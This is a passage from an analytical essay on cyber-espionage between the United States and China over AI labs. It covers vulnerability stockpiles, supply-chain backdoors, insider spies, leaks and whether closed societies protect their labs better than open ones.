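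A state would have been saving old, severe flaws. If outsiders now find such flaws 6 to 11 times as fast, and RAND's 5.7 per cent rises in proportion, a secret stock would lose between 30 and 48 per cent of its flaws each year, or 15 to 24 out of 50 instead of three. This is a rough extrapolation from two unrelated data sets, and an agency's flaws may be better hidden than the average. But a single case from October 2026, also in Lbath and colleagues, suggests that rediscovery is getting faster. Three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language common on websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended.

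Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect the contest to depend less on who holds secret flaws and more on how fast defenders can review and release fixes. If they are right, the leader's best models can still give it some months of exclusive knowledge of flaws, during which it can patch its own systems first, but the practice of saving a flaw for years is in decline. That weakens the claim that a state could use its stockpile to penetrate rival labs, but it also reduces the harm that stockpiling does to the state's own security.

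### Who controls the suppliers

A state can create a weakness that it does not share by making a product that other states use. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the Soviet Union and China were never customers because they suspected the company's Western ties. The scheme gave the United States extensive intelligence on its weaker rivals and friends, but almost none directly from its two main adversaries.

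The United States and China each supply parts of the other's AI infrastructure. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, while Chinese companies make many of the transformers, batteries and power electronics that go into American data centres. A hidden function in a chip could in principle help an intruder steal, sabotage or observe the model that the chip processes. A transformer never handles the model weights, so its maker might be able to sabotage a data centre by cutting the power, but couldn't copy anything.

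There is little public evidence of hidden functions on either side. In 2019 American officials seized a large Chinese-made transformer and sent it to Sandia, a national laboratory, but never published what they found. In May 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid. It also reported that inverters in the United States were switched off from China in November 2024, and that two suppliers then had a commercial dispute. These cases don't show that a state is preparing to attack data centres, but the inverter incident shows that power equipment can be shut down remotely.

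### The H20 dispute and chip location checks

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and the American government had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator published no evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or remote off switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers.

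The regulator's suspicion made some strategic sense even without evidence. American labs don't use the H20, so a weakness found only in that chip would be an almost perfect "nobody but us" weakness. But the H20 shares much of its design and software with chips that American labs do use, so the designers would have to confine the weakness to the parts that differ.

The regulator also pointed to American proposals for tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, to catch smugglers. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

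A location check could show American officials where a cluster of chips sits, but not what a lab is training there. A chip that stopped working unless a server approved it would be much more powerful and much riskier. If American data centres used the same mechanism, anyone who stole the approval key or broke into the server could shut them down, leaving AI labs with the same problem Juniper's customers had.

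Publicly announced controls can also lead the rival to stop buying. After the H20 dispute, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the chip. As with Crypto AG's machines, a chip gives its maker no access to the labs of a state that refuses to buy it.

### What separate technology would change

China was already moving away from foreign suppliers. Under Document 79, a 2022 directive that the Wall Street Journal described in 2024, state-owned companies must replace foreign software by 2027. In November 2025, Reuters reported guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips. The United States has also restricted Chinese telecoms equipment.

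If the separation went far enough, more flaws would move to the second row of the earlier table. The NSA could keep a flaw in a Chinese chip secret without exposing any American lab, and China could do the same with American software that it no longer used. Buchanan notes that attack and defence do not conflict when a state intercepts the communications of a foreign military that uses technology of its own. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies could read Enigma messages while protecting their own with SIGABA.

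But separation would give each state weaknesses to exploit that it does not share. Each could then attack more easily without hurting itself. In the contest model, this is close to a rise in k, which favours neither state. The remaining question is whether one state would gain more than the other.

The United States might gain at first, because Chinese replacements would be new and their users would have had less practice in defending them. New software tends to have more undiscovered flaws. Herr and colleagues mention a simulation in which the rediscovery rate was 9 per cent for immature software and under 1 per cent for mature code, though its makers never published the method. But American products are sold all over the world, so Chinese hackers can buy copies and study them, whereas an American agency may struggle to get hold of a system that a Chinese lab built for itself.

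Complete separation is also unlikely, because engineers in both countries rely on open-source code. Third countries are in the weakest position. A state with no chip or software industry of its own has to buy from one superpower or the other, and its supplier can leave weaknesses in exported products that it removes at home. The supplier can then use those weaknesses to get into the buyer's systems without having them in its own.

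### Breaking in to get warning

Breaking into a rival's networks can also help a state defend its own. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan argues that states often do this for defensive reasons, because the best place to learn about a coming attack is inside the attacker's systems. Leaked NSA documents describe one such operation, in which the agency broke into the computers of Chinese military hackers and learned what they had taken and whom they planned to target next.

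In 2014 Dutch intelligence got into the network of a Russian hacking group and a security camera outside its office, according to the newspaper de Volkskrant. The Dutch warned the Americans about an intrusion at the State Department, which helped the defenders force the Russians out. The Netherlands is a small country, so a state doesn't need to be a superpower to get this kind of access.

The benefit could be large if the warnings were complete. In the earlier example, 20 attempts at 5 per cent each gave B a 64 per cent chance of getting in. If A learned of half the attempts in advance and stopped them, B's chance would fall to 40 per cent. To cut it to 20 per cent, A would need warning of nearly four attempts in five.

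That standard looks very hard to meet. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, yet North Korea's hackers badly damaged Sony Pictures in 2014. American officials had seen early signs but hadn't grasped how serious they were. The operations that matter most for an AI lab would also be the ones a rival hides best, even from its own staff.

Warning connects the two claims more closely than anything else here, because if A is better at breaking in than B, it also gets more warnings, which improve its defence. But those warnings come from inside the rival's intelligence service. Knowing what a Chinese lab is training doesn't reveal which American engineer a Chinese agent has approached, and a state could have good access to the spy agency and none to the lab. B can also look for warnings inside A's agencies.

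Buchanan worries mainly about how such intrusions look to the target. A state that discovers foreign hackers in its networks can't easily tell whether they came to watch or to prepare an attack, and access gained for one purpose can serve the other. If China found American intruders in an AI lab, it would have good reason to expect sabotage, whatever Washington intended. It would probably tighten its security, so the United States would lose its access, and it might step up its own attacks.

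Even good access to a rival's secrets may give warning too late. Codebreakers caught Klaus Fuchs four years after he had handed over the description of the atomic bomb.

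## Does a closed society protect its labs better than an open one?

Fuchs was on the staff at Los Alamos, so better locks would not have kept him out. A state's laws partly determine how it can guard against such insiders. China can read its researchers' messages, question their relatives and refuse to let them leave the country. The United States mostly can't, and its AI labs are private companies that hire worldwide. Several American writers have concluded that openness makes their country easier to steal from. If they are right, the United States has a disadvantage that neither money nor better models will quickly remove.

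### American strengths that help an intruder

The fullest version of the argument is in *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities*, a 2018 Hoover Institution essay by Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a British official on loan to Harvard (not the AI researcher of the same name). The essay lists six American strengths that foreign hackers can turn against the country: economic dominance, reliance on digital networks, an open society, transparent government, respect for law and light regulation.

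Some differences between the United States and China matter especially to AI labs. American firms own most of the commercial secrets worth stealing. The American government has limited access to the private networks that attacks pass through, while the Chinese government can access domestic communications, demand source code and forbid online anonymity. American publishers rarely face penalties for printing classified material, and leakers face milder punishment than they would in an authoritarian state. Washington has also been slow to impose security standards on technology companies. Lohn similarly complains that state AI laws in California and New York make only abstract demands about developers' cyber defences.

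Goldsmith and Russell think openness weakens American attacks too. The United States has a policy of not stealing foreign trade secrets to benefit its own companies, partly because it has no principled way to choose which company should get them. If the NSA stole a training method from DeepSeek, it would have to choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or give the method to all of them. A Chinese agency could simply give a stolen American method to a state-backed lab. The NSA wouldn't have to choose a company if the US government ran its own AI project. The policy also doesn't forbid sabotage or observation for national security.

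Fear of retaliation also holds Washington back. In 2012 American officials prepared options for a cyberattack on Iranian hackers who had disrupted the websites of American banks. They dropped the idea after the treasury secretary argued that the banks couldn't withstand Iranian retaliation. A president considering sabotage of a Chinese lab would have to weigh a similar risk to American power grids.

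Goldsmith and Russell write that they can't measure these disadvantages or weigh them against what the country gains from its digital economy. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with them in a post on Security Boulevard, *Are Free Societies at a Disadvantage in National Cybersecurity* (2018). He adds that some attacks on a free country wouldn't matter to a totalitarian one. A forged news story before an election is an example, but a stolen model is not, because a closed state would mind losing one as much as an open state would.

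### Clarke and Knake's scores

Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, and Robert Knake tried to put numbers on the difference in their 2010 book *Cyber War*. They scored five states on offence, defence and how little each depends on computer networks.

| State | Offence | Defence | Low dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
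| Russia | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

In Clarke's scoring of countries' strength in cyber war, the United States has the best attackers but the lowest total. North Korea comes first because an enemy could find little there to damage. LinuxSecurity's *Is the US the nation most vulnerable to cyberattack* quotes Clarke's conclusion that American offensive skill "cannot make up for the weaknesses in our defensive position". China can also cut its networks off from the rest of the internet, according to the summary of Clarke's book in The Daily Beast's *Cyberattacks Could Cripple U.S*. An essay in The Republic of Agora (2025) makes a similar point, that China, Iran and Russia have worked to isolate their domestic internet and that a liberal democracy doesn't have that option.

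The scores describe a war between whole countries, so they fit AI labs badly. The third column hardly matters, since every lab that trains a leading model depends entirely on computers. Without that column, China and Russia have 11 points each, the United States and North Korea 9, and Iran 7. The United States scores 1 for defence because its government doesn't protect privately owned banks, pipelines and power grids. That matters for a lab's electricity supply, but an American lab can disconnect its own training site without disconnecting the country. Employees could still reveal secrets if either the site or the whole country were disconnected.

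### Control over researchers

A closed state's clearest advantage is its control over people. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and couldn't travel freely.

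American labs can't do this to their staff. A government project could come closer, because people with security clearances accept background checks and must report foreign travel. But those people can still resign, and without a criminal charge or a court order the government can't normally stop them from boarding a plane. American employers may monitor work computers closely, but they have no right to read an employee's private messages or to know whom the employee meets on weekends.

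The gap in protection between closed and open societies is narrower for secret government sites than for ordinary companies. An open society can run closed institutions, as the United States does at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Chinese AI companies are less closed than a missile factory, because their engineers change employers, publish papers and hire people who trained abroad.

The travel limits are evidence that Beijing worries about what its researchers might say abroad, but they don't show that Chinese labs are secure. A state with reliable protection at home might worry less. Even with these limits, an intelligence service can recruit a researcher inside China, or a supplier whom nobody has told to avoid Americans.

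### A poll of ten experts

Dean provides the only numerical estimate of the difference. At the online session in January 2025 that also produced his sabotage estimate, participants considered a government AI project with 200 top researchers, chosen to keep spies out. They gave a 51 per cent chance that an American project would still contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, and about a 32 per cent chance that a Chinese project would.

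If the researchers' loyalties are independent, these answers imply that about 0.36 per cent of the American researchers and 0.19 per cent of the Chinese ones would be compromised. At those rates, an American project could share a secret with 62 people, and a Chinese project with 117, before the chance of including a spy reached 20 per cent.

Ten people took part, and Dean gives a response rate of 90 per cent, so perhaps only nine answered. He doesn't publish the individual replies. If the figures are averages, one participant answering 90 per cent instead of 40 would have moved the result by five points, about a quarter of the gap between the two countries.

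The main problem is that the participants' answers may simply repeat the common belief that China is hard to spy on. They were attending an AI security session run from Berkeley, so they probably knew American labs at first hand and Chinese labs through news reports. A bigger sample of similar people wouldn't solve this. Dean also reads the result as comparing Chinese success against America with American success against China. But the question covered spies from any foreign country, so some participants may have been thinking of the many other states that would want to watch an American project.

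Dean's forecast cites the poll but makes little use of the gap. He estimates that at the end of 2025, ten of the 1,500 people with access at the leading American company are compromised, and ten of 1,000 at its Chinese rival, a higher rate. In his forecast, the Chinese company gets rid of its last spy in May 2027 and the American one in August. China's protection of its algorithmic secrets overtakes America's in 2027, partly because it has gathered its researchers in one place, but falls behind again within months, towards the end of the year, because its AI is worse.

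### Prosecutions in the United States

American court records provide firmer evidence that people inside the labs take secrets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, mentions the best-known case, that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024. Over about a year he copied more than a thousand files on Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while building his own AI company in China. According to the indictment, a colleague once scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work when he was in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

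The files contained no model weights, but some described how Google links thousands of chips together to train a model, information a rival lab would want. Google's controls were weak against an authorised employee who took files gradually. Stricter controls, like those in the SL5 draft, might have caught him without any change in American law.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of which country has more spies. They include only people who were caught and publicly tried, and China tries accused spies in secret. Some theft doesn't involve states. In August 2025 the American AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

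Lohn describes how the Chinese government tries to bring AI expertise home. It attracts some researchers with money, through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and puts pressure on others. Lohn's example of pressure is Operation Fox Hunt, which Beijing presents as a pursuit of corrupt officials who have fled abroad. The FBI says the operation also targets critics of the government, and that Chinese agents have threatened relatives who still live in China. A researcher threatened this way is a victim. The danger comes from what the state can do to the family, so labs can reduce it by giving employees a confidential way to report threats and by making sure that no single person can take much out.

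Treating Chinese-born researchers as suspects would be unjust, and it would also be poor security. Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were born in New York. Snowden, Martin and Schulte were all Americans. Security focused on foreigners would have missed nearly every insider in the older cases.

The United States has tried something close to this approach. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that came to target university scientists accused of failing to declare Chinese funding. Several cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the programme a month later, after critics said it had cast suspicion on a whole community.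 In a survey of about 1,300 scholars of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. The sample wasn't random, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Lohn still thinks that American policies which drove away foreign talent have helped China recruit.

### The CIA's lost sources

The strongest evidence that a closed state can root out spies comes from China. In May 2017 the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, and that at least a dozen of them were killed. According to people who spoke to the newspaper, officials shot one CIA informant in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

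American investigators disagreed about how China had found them. Some suspected a mole, particularly Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence secrets to China, but prosecutors never publicly charged him with causing the deaths. Other investigators thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that the system was poorly protected and that the CIA had first used it in the Middle East, where hostile governments were less skilled at monitoring the internet.

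Both explanations involve a failure on the American side. China's surveillance and its willingness to execute people made the failure much deadlier, and may have discouraged others from taking the same risk. But the United States had still placed many sources inside one of the most closely watched governments in the world. By the New York Times's account, the CIA's information about that government's inner workings in 2010 was the best it had been for years.

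A Chinese case supports the same conclusion. In 2016 state television announced that Huang Yu, a former employee of a cryptography institute in Chengdu, had been sentenced to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service between 2002 and 2011. China had good reason to guard that institute closely but still took years to catch him.

### Leaks from Chinese state systems

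Large numbers of documents have also leaked from China. In February 2024 someone used a public website for programmers to post more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, the hacking contractor whose employees the United States later charged. The files included contracts with Chinese police and security agencies, lists of targets in at least 20 foreign governments and territories, and chat messages in which employees complained about their pay. Nobody outside knows who posted them, but an unhappy employee is a plausible guess. If that is right, a company working for the security services couldn't stop an employee from publishing its secrets.

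The other cases vary in how much they show about security around the most valuable secrets:

- In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what he said were Shanghai police records on a billion people, for about $200,000. Security researchers found that a page for managing the data had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year.
- In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could read. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch.
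- In September 2025 more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work records and messages appeared online from a company and a state research laboratory that help to build China's internet censorship system.

The alleged theft from the Tianjin supercomputing centre, which came to light in 2026, would be larger than any of these if the seller's claim is true.

Of the four mistakes, only DeepSeek's happened at a leading AI lab. It exposed customers' data and internal details, but Wiz didn't report finding model weights. The censorship leak weakens the closed-society argument more, because the people who lost the files were experts in controlling information. But none of these organisations had anything like SL5 security, so we can learn as little from their leaks about a sealed Chinese AI project as we can from the NSA and CIA leaks about a sealed American one.

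### Can secrecy hide weak security?

Researchers who rank countries disagree sharply about China's cyber defences. Austin (2020), in *The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences*, notes that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, ranked China 27th for cybersecurity, behind countries such as Croatia and Egypt. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that comparatively loose security held China and Russia back, according to Slashdot's *China's Cyber Power At Least a Decade Behind the US, Study Finds*. But Harvard's Belfer Center ranked China first for the strength of its defences, according to The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills*.

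The rankings measure different things. The United Nations index scores formal commitments such as laws, training and international cooperation, while Harvard's combines a state's capabilities with how much it seems to want them. Neither measures whether an intruder could get in. If anything, the disagreement between them shows how little outsiders can see of a state's actual defenses.

Goldsmith and Russell point out that the United States is unusually open about its losses, since many would reach the press anyway and voters expect an explanation. China can keep its losses quiet. The public record of intrusions therefore makes the United States look worse, relative to China, than it is. Hjortdal's *China's Use of Cyber Warfare* (2011) reports a view that China suffers as many attacks as it launches, and adds that some people in the West gain larger budgets by exaggerating Chinese abilities.

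Goldsmith and Russell treat publicity as a weakness, because each announced loss followed by a feeble response encourages the next attacker. They say less about how publicity helps defenders. When reporters or an official review describe how an intruder got in, other organisations can look for the same gap. After the Shanghai police leak, Chinese social media platforms blocked searches and posts about it, so other offices with similar databases had less chance to learn what went wrong.

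Chinese officials and companies may also have more to fear from reporting a fault. In December 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because one of the company's researchers had found Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws in years, and reported it to the software's maker without promptly telling the ministry. The suspension probably taught other companies to report to the ministry sooner. A manager who finds foreign hackers in his own network faces a harder choice, because telling Beijing may end his career and saying nothing may keep the intruder hidden. How often managers stay silent is unknown.

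American companies are also tempted to hide breaches. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its AI systems work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later, so openness did produce scrutiny, but far too late to help another lab with the same problem. The American government has also cut back its own scrutiny. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had written the critical report on Microsoft. They were investigating the Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies at the time.

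### What openness brings in

An open country can hire people whom a closed one loses or never attracts. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research arm, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A lab that excluded people by national origin could lose more than a third of its best staff, including some who would then go to work for the rival. Lohn, who takes Chinese espionage seriously, recommends visas and a welcoming climate to attract and keep more foreign researchers.

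Security teams also hire internationally, so some of this talent works on defence. Outside researchers probe American products and often report what they find, as Wiz did for DeepSeek. Allied intelligence services share warnings that can be valuable, such as the Dutch tip about Russian hackers at the State Department. Allies also bring risk, as when the Americans trusted Britain's clearance of Fuchs.

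Ukraine is the best evidence that an open country can defend itself when it makes the effort. The Republic of Agora notes that Russia's repeated attacks on Ukraine's power grid, banks and communications have had limited success, largely because of defences Ukraine built over a decade. But those attacks were meant to disrupt services, and protecting one small secret from spies is a different problem.

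Publishing their work also makes Chinese labs look better protected than they are. Most of the leading ones release the weights of their best models, or did until recently, so an American thief has little reason to steal them. Dean expects Chinese companies to keep few algorithmic secrets while they are behind, because sharing ideas at home helps them more than leaks to the Americans would hurt them. The lack of any known American theft of a Chinese model is therefore not evidence of good security. A rival could still want unreleased models, training data or early warning of a lab's plans, and it could try to sabotage a training run. If Chinese labs take the lead, they will probably publish less, and they will then have more to protect and little experience of keeping secrets.

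### Applying the four tests

The openness argument does better on the first test than most of the other arguments, because the laws and political systems of China and the United States differ. Each country would also find it fairly hard to copy the other. The United States could adopt stricter vetting and closed sites, but its courts and voters would probably reject the changes needed to confine its researchers to the country. China could allow more outside scrutiny of its security, though its leaders have shown little interest in that.

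If openness makes labs easier to enter, Chinese spies will find American labs easier to penetrate than American spies will find Chinese ones. This supports the claim that China could penetrate American labs and still defend its own, and it counts against both parts of the same claim for the United States.

The poll gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the contest model, the product that has to reach 16 for both claims to hold is the ratio of one state's odds of a successful attack (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) to the other's. In the poll, the odds of a spy are 51 to 49, or 1.04, in the American project and 31.7 to 68.3, or 0.46, in the Chinese project. The ratio is about 2.2 in China's favour.

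That is far below what China would need. The United States starts from the inverse, about 0.45, so it would have to improve roughly 36-fold to reach 16. The calculation rests on ten people's answers to one question about one way of getting in, so it isn't a measurement. Still, it suggests that even people who think China has the advantage don't think it is large enough to make both claims true.

The rivalry between Israel and Iran suggests that a closed society's advantage is easy to overcome. Iran executes people it convicts of spying for Israel and keeps its nuclear scientists under guard. Israeli agents nevertheless broke into a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018 and took about half a tonne of records from Iran's nuclear weapons programme. In June 2025 Iran claimed that it had obtained thousands of documents on Israel's nuclear programme, but it has published little that outsiders could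 check. On the public evidence, Israel, the more open society, has done better at both stealing its rival's secrets and protecting its own most important ones, probably because its intelligence services are much more skilled.
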